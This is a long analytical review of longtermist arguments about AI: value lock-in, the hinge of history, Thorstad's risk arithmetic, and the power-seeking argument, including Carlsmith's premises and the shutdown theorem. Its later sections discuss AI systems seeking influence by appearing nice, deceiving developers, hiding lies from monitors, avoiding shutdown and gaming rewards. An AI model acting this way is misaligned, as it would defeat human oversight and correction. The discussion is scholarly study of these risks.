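MacAskill describes how a world government could stay in power indefinitely without starting with a plan to do so. Its leaders first secure their power for 10 years. They use that time to find ways of staying in power for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure 40 more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the decisive moment could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

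The idea depends on each period being longer than the one before. Suppose a regime has a 90% chance of surviving each period. If every period lasts 10 years, the regime has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of lasting one century and about a 12% chance of lasting two. If the periods start at 10 years and double in length each time, it has the same 35% chance of lasting about 10,000 years and the same 12% chance of lasting about 10 million.

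Earlier dictators could not keep doubling the length of time for which their rule was secure, because they grew old and their successors started again with less authority. MacAskill describes mechanisms by which a future regime might do this, but does not show that one would. Even a regime that had dealt with every domestic threat would still face foreign rivals.

### Will competition continue?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the argument. He points out that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Cities and nations outlive their members, but their values still change. Software does not age, but it "rots" as the systems around it change.

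These examples are convincing about immortality on its own. They are less convincing against an AI-enforced constitution, because no city has ever been able to consult its founders, and because an archived copy of a program stays the same even when the version in use changes. But the constitution works only if the enforcer can defeat everyone who wants something different, and Hanson's objection is strongest on this point. He thinks a single power could take over the world and impose its values only if one AI system improved extremely quickly while everyone else stood still. He considers that unlikely, and expects many powers to go on competing.

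Competition can also have permanent results, possibly ones that nobody chose. Assadi gives the example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land could feed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though few people would have chosen this if asked. Similarly, if digital minds could copy and modify themselves, those that worked hardest and cared least about anything else might gradually replace the rest.

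A future like that could be very stable and still leave people today with no influence over it. If every starting point leads to the same hard-working minds, it makes no difference in the end which country built AGI first or what was in its constitution. In Tarsney's terms, neither S nor the state the world would have been in without S lasts. So competition threatens the case for shaping AI even if the world eventually stops changing.

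Assadi names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a large advantage for defenders. If competition will prevail without any of them, the probability of such a future is at least the probability that all three are absent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a world government, a 30% chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 30% chance of a large defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance of none is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. To dismiss such a future, one would have to be very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

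Karnofsky, responding to an earlier critique on Hanson's blog, agrees that technology seems less likely to end competition than to end ageing, natural disasters or poor control over a population. But he describes several ways competition might end. A lead of a few months in automating science might amount to several centuries' progress and let one power dominate. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be too hard to attack. None of this is far-fetched if AI speeds up research as much as Karnofsky expects. If the speed-up is slower, or rivals can copy each other's systems, a lead of a few months might not be enough for one power to dominate.

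Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth indefinitely would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This matters less than it may seem, because Tarsney's solar system calculation stops after 500 million years, and even an effect that lasted 500,000 years would last far longer than anything in recorded history.

MacAskill's book recommends institutions strong enough to limit competition between values, so that humanity has time to reflect before it commits itself to anything. He recognises the paradox that preventing a worse lock-in would require locking in some institutions first. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger, because any body powerful enough to stop nations from competing would also be powerful enough to impose its own values permanently. Both could be right. If competition continues, it may undo everyone's efforts, and if a central authority ends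 it, what lasts will depend on who controls that authority.

### What remains without lock-in?

Karnofsky calls his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and lists it among the weakest parts of his "most important century" series, but he argues that much of the series holds without it. If AI transforms the world but billions of years of unpredictable change follow, this would still be humanity's last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something else, and people would still be paying far too little attention to it.

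That is a good reason to take AI seriously, but it does not make the general argument work for longtermists. If the effects of the transition eventually fade, the case for shaping it depends on how much that would help people over the next few centuries, compared with other ways of helping them.

Karnofsky has a better reply, which does not require anyone to lock in a particular set of values. He describes three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever they choose, competition might fill the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive minds, or the world might remain truly dynamic, perhaps because people had put safeguards in place against the other two. If all three are possible, and events this century determine which one humanity gets, then this century matters enormously even if the world stays dynamic, because securing an open future would itself be a lasting achievement.

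This broadens the case, but the effect still has to last. If the safeguards lapse after two hundred years, the other possibilities return and the earlier success matters little. So Karnofsky's dynamic future needs at least one permanent feature, the protection of its openness. Hanson's worry about who would enforce that protection applies here too.

An invented example gives a sense of how much depends on lock-in. Suppose a good decision about AI has a 99% chance of mattering for an average of 100 years, and a 1% chance of becoming part of an arrangement that lasts for an average of 10 million years. Its expected duration is

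0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,099 years.

If the decision does the same amount of good every year, about 99.9% of its expected value comes from the 1% chance of lock-in. The general argument therefore doesn't require lock-in to be probable, but without that 1% chance, almost all the long-run value disappears. A 1% chance is far larger than the minuscule probabilities that trouble Tarsney, although the chance that any one person's work changes the decision might be that small.

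The main exception is extinction, which would be permanent even without AI-enforced constitutions. Someone who rejects everything in *AGI and Lock-in* could still think it very important to prevent AI from killing everyone. But this would be a specific argument for shaping AI, because they would have to explain how AI might cause human extinction. The general argument also covers who builds AGI, how nations share power and which values AI systems learn, and for these it depends almost entirely on lock-in.

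It also matters when lock-in happens. Karnofsky observes that a society that avoids lock-in this year can still choose it next year, but one that has chosen it may never be able to go back, so even a small risk adds up. If the chance of lock-in is 5% each century, the chance that it happens within fifty centuries is about 92%. But the chance that it happens this century is only 5%, and if it happens in the fortieth of those centuries, the people alive then will make the decisions that last.

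## Is this century special enough to act now?

If the events that settle the future may be centuries away, people who want to improve it could invest their money instead of working on AI today, and leave the money to someone who will be alive closer to the time. MacAskill (2020) argued in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that altruists who care about everyone equally, whenever they live, should generally do this. The philosopher Derek Parfit, by contrast, believed that humanity was living through the "hinge of history". Clarke's general argument is that shaping AI is one of humanity's best bets, so Clarke needs to show that it is a better bet than saving.

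A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. The rest of the world would be much richer by then too, so each dollar might buy less influence. If the fund's return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, its share of the economy becomes about seven times as large. The sevenfold figure is the better guide wherever influence depends on outspending other people, as it does in politics. But if there is a 1% chance each year that a war or a dishonest trustee wipes out the fund, it has only about a 13% chance of lasting 200 years, and its expected share ends up slightly smaller than at the start.

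Saving resources for later is a mistake if the present offers opportunities that later generations will not have. MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if spent directly at that time instead of invested. This depends on what people know as well as on what they could do, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one.

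MacAskill describes two worldviews on which the present, or the near future, would be extraordinarily influential. On the Time of Perils view, whose name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to handle it, and will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. On the Value Lock-In view, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI will soon let whoever is in charge preserve their values indefinitely. Both views also require that people can affect the outcome.

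### The argument from priors

MacAskill tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to settle the stars. He argues that, before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million.

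Evidence can overcome a low prior, but it would have to be very strong. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence that is about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill puts that ratio at around three for a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. He also thinks that when people conclude they live at the most important moment in history, they are more likely to have reasoned badly than to be right, just as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order probably wasn't shuffled.

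Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will have an enormous future, so anyone who knew it was true could stop worrying about extinction. But Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. Mogensen therefore suggests a version in which the *expected* number of future people is enormous, but the actual number might be small.

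Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. The prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is the average value of 1/N, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average value of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, a given person has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being in the top million, so the overall prior is at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

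Mogensen's reply defeats the most extreme version of the argument. But the probability it adds comes entirely from futures in which few people are left to be influential. Such futures are not evidence that anyone could prevent the extinction, so people have to look for that evidence in the world itself.

MacAskill finds two ways in which the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a given amount of money is a larger share of total wealth than it would be in a civilisation spread across the galaxy. The economy is also growing at a rate that cannot last. At just 2% a year, 10,000 years of growth would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth matters because a society that invents things quickly is more likely to discover the technology that decides its future. MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within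 the next few thousand years, but he doesn't think the evidence favours people alive now over people in the coming centuries.

### Do later generations have more influence?

MacAskill also argues from history. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, had no idea how long humanity might last, and thought slavery and torture were acceptable. Such a person would have done more for the distant future by passing their money on to people today than by spending it themselves. Even in 1970, people could have done little about the risks from AI or synthetic biology. If influence has grown because knowledge has grown, it should keep growing, and people in 2200 will be able to do more with a donation than people can now.

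Mogensen points out that most of these comparisons are between the past and the present. They suggest that people today have more influence than their ancestors, but MacAskill says little to show that influence rose steadily in earlier periods. The argument also depends on a distinction between spending and investing that is hard to draw. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investing, but he seems to count a lasting change in a society's values as a result of spending. If investing means giving up immediate benefits for the sake of the distant future, then everything longtermists recommend is investing, including work on AI safety, which leaves no spending to compare it with.

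A rising trend in how much good spending can do also doesn't show whether people should spend or save now. As Mogensen says, that depends on the difference in how much good the two options available now would do. Suppose a sum of money could do 1 unit of good in 1600 whether its owner spent it or invested it, and the same sum can do 100 units today, again either way. Influence has grown a hundredfold, yet this gives nobody today any reason to save.

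The record since 1600 supports learning before acting more than it supports leaving a fund untouched for 200 years, and research done now is one way to learn.

### The most influential time, or influential enough?

Work on AI could be worth doing even if some later century is more influential. MacAskill anticipates this objection and answers that, if a more influential time is coming, altruists should send their resources there. That works only if the resources can arrive. Suppose a donation would do 10 units of good now, or 1,000 units, including the effects of growth, if it reached the right people in the year 3000. With a 0.5% chance of reaching them, waiting is worth 5 units in expectation, so spending the money now is better even though the year 3000 is far more influential.

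MacAskill accepts that only times we can reach matter, so he considers a weaker claim, that people today are among the most influential of the next thousand years. He thinks this is much more plausible but still unlikely. Neither claim has to be true to justify acting now, because a donor only needs to know whether funding work on AI would do more good than saving the money or giving to another available cause.

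By 2025 MacAskill had become much less sceptical. He told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by very rapid growth in AI's abilities. His earlier scepticism had relied on the outside view, which starts from how rarely any period turns out to be special. He now gave more weight to the inside view, which starts from the details of how something works, because people who reasoned that way had been right about the spread of COVID-19, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He admitted that his test of the two approaches was informal, and that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, did not share many of his views.

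His more concrete reason is that investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one. This can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress. In 2020 he complained that the case for a decisive moment rested on informal arguments instead of data or trends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites several trends, including a roughly 4.5-fold annual increase since 2010 in the computing power developers use for the largest training runs.

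These trends are good evidence that the period is unusual, but weaker evidence that a donor can influence it. As MacAskill warned in his chapter, rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable. The trends are a stronger argument against saving. A 200-year fund makes sense if the next two centuries resemble the last two, but much less sense if AI may settle important questions before the fund has doubled.

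People also face the choice between acting now and later on a shorter timescale. Instead of leaving money to wiser descendants, they could leave difficult problems to AI systems that will soon be wiser than anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is sensible for many problems, but identify two kinds that cannot wait. Some, such as new weapons, will arrive before there is a superintelligence that people can trust. Others can be solved only in advance. For example, rivals may agree to share power while neither knows who will win, but refuse once one of them is ahead.

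### How much is one safer century worth?

Even if people can reduce the risk of extinction this century, the long-run benefit depends on what happens afterwards. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows this with a model that he takes from Toby Ord. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, r, and that nothing after extinction has any value. If humanity survives this century, it gets this century's value and a chance at each later one:

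v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v / r.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × (v / r) = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk per century is high or low, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but makes survival worth less. If the risk is 10% per century, surviving this one is worth 10v. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%, and 5% of 10v is 0.5v. If the risk is 1% per century, survival is worth 100v, but halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by only half a percentage point, so the gain is again 0.5v.

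A cut of a given absolute size is *less* valuable when the risk is higher. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk gains 0.1v if the risk is 10% per century, and v if it is 1%. On these assumptions, the high risk that many longtermists cite does not support their claim that reducing existential risk is urgent.

Half the value of a century is still a great deal, since it is half of everything good that would happen to everyone in a hundred years. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be justified by its benefits to people alive today. But such work would no longer have the astronomical value that was supposed to make it a far higher priority than everything else.

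Reducing risk now is worth much more if this century is unusually dangerous. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v, and halving this century's risk gains 5% of that, or 50v. That is a hundred times the earlier gain, even though the action has the same effect on this century.

How large it is depends on how soon the danger passes and how far the risk falls. Thorstad's formula gives these gains from halving a 10% risk this century:

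| How long the risk stays at 10% | Risk then falls to 1% | Risk then falls to 0.1% | Risk then falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| 10 centuries | 2.2v | 19.7v | 194v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.8v | 3.4v |

Thorstad compares a long period of danger to a year in which someone has a 20% chance of dying each day. Surviving Monday would do them little good. But if the danger lasted only for the weekend, they should do almost anything to survive it.

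Other changes to the model help less. Halving the risk in every century, from 10% to 5%, would gain 10v. If successive centuries were worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, halving this century's risk would gain 5v. Faster growth in value can produce much larger gains, particularly if humanity spreads through space, but high risk reduces those gains even more sharply.

Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall. People who hope that humanity will become wiser give few details. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, treats consumption as the source of danger, but the technologies that worry people most are dangerous however much anyone consumes. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential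 risk. Thorstad does not assess the argument that AI will end the dangerous period, because doing so would take too long. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) likewise criticised only arguments that do not appeal to AI.

### Will AI make later centuries safer?

There is good reason to expect the risk of AI takeover itself to fall, because humanity may have to get through the arrival of superhuman AI only once, whereas an asteroid can strike in any century. If the systems that come to dominate are trustworthy, they can help to stop anyone from building ones that are not. This reason comes from the specific argument about misaligned systems taking power, not from the general claim that AI will transform the world, which gives no reason to expect safety afterwards.

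But ending AI risk would not be enough to reach the 50v figure. AI would also have to permanently remove nearly all the other dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for half of a 10% risk this century, and that the other 5%, mostly from engineered diseases and weapons, continues in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth 20v, and halving this century's total risk gains 1v, which is twice the constant-risk figure but far below 50v.

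In remarks quoted in a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the researcher Carl Shulman thinks it quite likely that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He says aligned AI would block misaligned AI "and many other things". AI could plausibly design vaccines in days, watch for new pathogens and verify arms treaties.

Rethink Priorities breaks the full case into 18 premises, covering the danger now, the later fall in risk, the value of the future and the moral theory that makes that value decisive. Its researchers consider it reasonable to give the case a low probability, and suggest that anyone relying on it alone would have to act on probabilities below 1%. They also say that some of the premises may be unnecessary, so the number of premises is weak evidence that the case is improbable, for the reasons Carlsmith gave about long chains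 of premises. Specific worries are stronger reasons for doubt. For example, AI might speed up dangerous biology faster than it improves defences, or humanity might survive AI and then face a danger that nobody has thought of.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people, which could make terrible weapons easy to build even if no system escapes control. An AI that faithfully obeys its user does not protect against a user who wants to start a plague. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that a century of progress compressed into a decade would include new weapons of mass destruction. If they are right, successful alignment could at first make the world more dangerous.

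Something would then have to keep those weapons out of everyone's hands for thousands of years. Bostrom suggests a single entity that controls civilisation and manages its risks, which would need lasting institutions that AI might make possible. So this reason for expecting safety depends on lock-in, and it raises Hanson's worry about central authority. The gain of 50v also requires a future that is good as well as safe. A permanent tyranny might face very little further risk, but only because most of the future's value would already be gone.

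Nobody has to be confident of such a future for it to matter. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 10%, halving this century's risk gains

0.1 × 50v + 0.9 × 0.5v = 5.45v.

That is about eleven times the constant-risk figure. With a 1% chance of the fall, the gain is about 1v, only twice the constant-risk figure. A 10% chance seems defensible, because AI could turn out in very different ways and many possible routes to safety have not been ruled out, but it is a judgement that existing evidence cannot settle.

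The model also exaggerates what is lost if humans die out. MacAskill argues in an essay for Forethought that another species might well evolve and build a civilisation, or that aliens might eventually settle this part of the universe. If their civilisations would be as good as a human one, preventing human extinction could be worth about 75% less than it seems, reducing 50v to 12.5v. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation of AI systems behind, so the value of preventing a takeover depends on how much worse that civilisation would be than a human one.

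Thorstad's arithmetic also applies to risks other than extinction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that longtermists have shifted their attention towards other risks from AI, one of which is a permanent dictatorship. If would-be dictators have a 10% chance of success in every century, stopping them this century secures, on average, only a limited period of freedom. Stopping them is far more valuable if the institutions that do it also make the next attempt much less likely to succeed.

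## Does the argument from power-seeking AI hold at each step?

The most fully developed specific argument is that people will build AI systems with the wrong goals, that power will be useful to these systems, and that they will take so much of it that humans never get it back. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, philosophers widely regard this as one of the two central arguments for existential risk from AI, along with the argument about runaway growth in AI's abilities. Its defenders have changed it a good deal since the early versions, mostly by dropping parts that critics had attacked.

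### The paperclip factory

When Garfinkel reviewed the arguments in 2018, the main sources were Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He found a common story in much of this writing. One AI system makes a huge jump in ability and becomes far more capable than any other system or any human. Its designers then give it a simple goal that leaves out much of what they care about. The system pursues the goal on its own, and nobody can stop it. In the standard illustration, the owner of a paperclip factory tells such a system to maximise paperclip production, and it takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

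Garfinkel doubted every element of this story. It is unclear why a single system should make such a jump. The story also assumes that the system becomes capable before it receives its goal, whereas in machine learning developers usually provide the goal or the feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as it learns. Finally, the story relies on human preferences being too subtle to write down, but machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters even though nobody can write down exactly how to do either.

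Garfinkel also found the evidence thin. The arguments used vague concepts such as "optimization power", and most were written before the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Many AI researchers who heard a summary found the arguments implausible, though hardly any had written a detailed reply. Garfinkel, who is not a technical researcher, did not consider any of these points decisive.

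The point about subtle preferences is a good reply to the paperclip story but a weaker reply to the worry behind it. A system could learn what people want without wanting it too, just as a good con man understands his victims' wishes without sharing them. Trainers can reward a system for what it does, but a system that understood its trainers might please them for reasons of its own.

### Losing the sudden jump

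That possibility is central to the second half of *What failure looks like*. In Christiano's story, training tries out enormous numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and the ones that seek influence survive because they behave well in order to gain it. This doesn't require a sudden jump, a single dominant system or a goal that somebody explicitly specifies.

Christiano doesn't know how common influence-seeking policies would be. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the designers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be useful. If it becomes sophisticated while its idea of the goal is still imperfect, training can improve its score just as well by making it seek influence slightly more as by correcting that idea. Christiano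 considers it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

Influence-seeking in AI systems would be hard to get rid of. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, a system that seeks influence does best by seeming nice. People would need automated monitors to keep up, and training those monitors could also produce influence-seeking. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

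Objections to the claim that AI systems will seek power don't apply to the half of the essay about slow failure, which doesn't depend on influence-seeking. An AI system can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should, because only the first is easy to measure.

Ngo's version, in which humans become only the second most powerful species, doesn't even depend on a particular route to takeover. Some writers support this idea by noting that humans control what happens to chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith, whose report is the overall analysis most similar to Ngo's, calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will decide how to train AI.

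Later versions of the argument no longer assume a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. This makes the argument harder to refute, but also more dependent on the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's version is the easiest to check because it gives every step a probability, conditional on all the earlier premises being true. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These systems can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people.

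| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
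| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises exactly. The estimate is unstable. It moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood, and using low or high figures for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

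In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without listing new figures for the premises. Greater confidence that APS systems are coming could not explain all of that increase. With both of the first two premises at 100%, the product is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%.

AI progress since 2021 can at most roughly double the original 5%, unless it is also evidence about how hard these systems are to control. To get above 10%, Carlsmith must also have come to think a later premise is more likely, or given more weight to takeovers that the argument doesn't cover.

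People disagree about whether multiplying stages like this is misleading, but the table shows which steps Carlsmith doubts most. Raising both of the 40% figures to 80% would make the product about 21%, and lowering both to 10% would make it about 0.3%.

One of the 40% figures is for the premise that safe systems will be hard to build. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a useful system that would avoid seeking power in every possible situation. But the premise covers only the situations a system will actually meet, and Carlsmith is much less sure that power-seeking will be hard to prevent in those. Developers can limit what the system is able to do, monitor it, and train it hard against any power-seeking they observe. A misaligned system also has to look attractive enough for somebody to use it. It might manage this by deceiving its developers, but only if it cares about being used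 and nobody catches it. Even without deception, a company may release a system it knows is flawed because the system is profitable or a rival has released one.

The other 40% is for the step from serious damage to a permanent loss of human power. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is terrible but far from ending human control. To go further, AI systems would need to get computing power, money, and either robots or human helpers while people, perhaps with AI of their own, tried to stop them. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first. These "warning shots" might lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, and humanity has so far chosen not to clone people. In a 2020 interview that Carlsmith quotes, Garfinkel similarly argued that if AI progresses gradually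 and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic.

Carlsmith thinks this is too optimistic. People can notice a problem without solving it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching a consensus about it in the 1980s, yet climate change was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote. A quick fix may also only hide a problem. For example, a system punished for lying may learn to tell only lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people will catch, so there could be fewer warnings even as the danger grows. Some developers may also carry on because they see less risk than others do, or are willing to accept more.

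These are good reasons to think that warnings might fail, but not that they usually would. People also have a more immediate reason to act when a computer system starts stealing their money than when temperatures rise slowly.

### Is power useful, or worth any price?

The premises about building safe systems and about power-seeking both rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. Bostrom's list of such means includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Thorstad argues that writers who appeal to instrumental convergence often run together three different claims:

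1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

Agents may not pursue power even when it would be useful to them, because most agents care about several things. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Agents that pursue some power also need not pursue all of it. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, but hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and most people would dislike the idea even if they thought they could succeed.

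Thorstad says the argument from power-seeking needs the claim about catastrophic amounts of power. This may be slightly too demanding, because Carlsmith needs only some of the systems in use to behave this way, and a few people in history have tried to conquer everyone they could reach. But if only a few systems want to take over, the others can help people stop them. The less common the motive, the harder it is to defend Carlsmith's premise that humans permanently lose power.

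The usual informal defence is that developers will release misaligned systems, and that these systems would go as far as disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" is far too broad a term, since it would include a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that nothing could outweigh it.

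Real examples of misalignment are much milder. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when placed somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that systems with broader training are less likely to make such mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

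The answer shows that the model knows what people find acceptable. It is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do with tools, a difficult task and little supervision, and a system planning a takeover would give the same answer. The behavior of recent systems on real tasks is better evidence. But Thorstad is right that a bucket over the head does not show that systems will go on to make catastrophic mistakes, and anyone who thinks they will has to explain how the mistakes would become catastrophic.

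### What the shutdown theorem proves

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021), which models an agent that moves between states of the world, each with its own reward. In the paper's example, the agent's first move takes it to a room on the left, a room on the right, or permanent shutdown. It can move around inside a room but can never leave. The room on the right offers the most options and shutdown offers the fewest.

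Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards by following the best plan, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula leaves out because power is about the future. The average is over all the goals the agent might have, and the factor at the front turns the total into an average per step.

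Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down can only stay as it is, so its power is 0.5, the average reward. If an agent is in the doorway of a room and can go to any one of nine states and stay there, its power is 0.9, the average of the highest of nine such numbers. A patient agent choosing between shutdown and this room will choose shutdown only if shutdown has the highest reward of all ten states, a one-in-ten chance.

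The theorem doesn't depend on random rewards. It applies to any set of rewards, shuffled among the states in every possible way. If the options available after one choice include a copy of all those available after another, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues conclude that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

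Thorstad objects that the theorem is not enough to support the argument. People can't simply turn off a system that resists shutdown, which matters if the system is already trying to do something terrible, but its resistance doesn't show that it would try. "Power" in the theorem means only the ability to get what one wants, and an agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more options. The theorem does not prove the conjecture that an agent would go from keeping its own options open to taking everyone else's resources.

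He also shows that the same reasoning can be used to make agents harmless. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move freely but only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If the room has nine states and Dreamland has 91, the highest of the hundred random rewards will be in Dreamland 91% of the time. The theorem then implies that most agents would go to Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to remove the danger. If that conclusion is wrong, it is presumably because a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and would not care how many there were. But then it is hard to see why the number of alternatives to shutdown should matter either.

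A reasonable reply is that people build AI agents to change things in the outside world, such as software or the treatment of a disease. An agent with goals of that kind gains nothing from shutdown or from counting sheep, and it has a reason to stay out of Dreamland. But this reply assumes that the agent's goals concern the outside world, and the theorem was supposed to work for nearly any goal.

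Thorstad's most damaging objection is that the number of shuffles favouring an outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. His genes and upbringing made some values far more probable than others, and training does the same for an AI system. Turner and colleagues' model does not include training, so it cannot show which goals a real system would end up with.

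Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to fill this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only the goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Such goals can match in every situation the agent has met but differ in new ones. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent that learned one of these goals would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is a clear improvement on shuffling every reward. How worrying the result is depends on which of the remaining goals training tends to produce. If systems that learn from human writing tend to pick up ordinary human scruples, as Thorstad's argument suggests, training may rarely produce the dangerous goals, even if many of them are consistent with the training rewards.

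### Incentives without predictions

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion from decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He asks what an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), such desires would only bias the agent towards certain choices, not guarantee them. One bias is towards keeping options open. But Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer other agents to interact with. A bias towards having options also differs from a bias towards making them as secure as possible, which might lead an agent to remove every human who could interfere.

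Thorstad takes Gallow to show that nobody can derive dangerous behaviour from minimal assumptions about what agents want. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) draws the milder conclusion that such critiques don't refute the safety concern but change what evidence is needed to support it.

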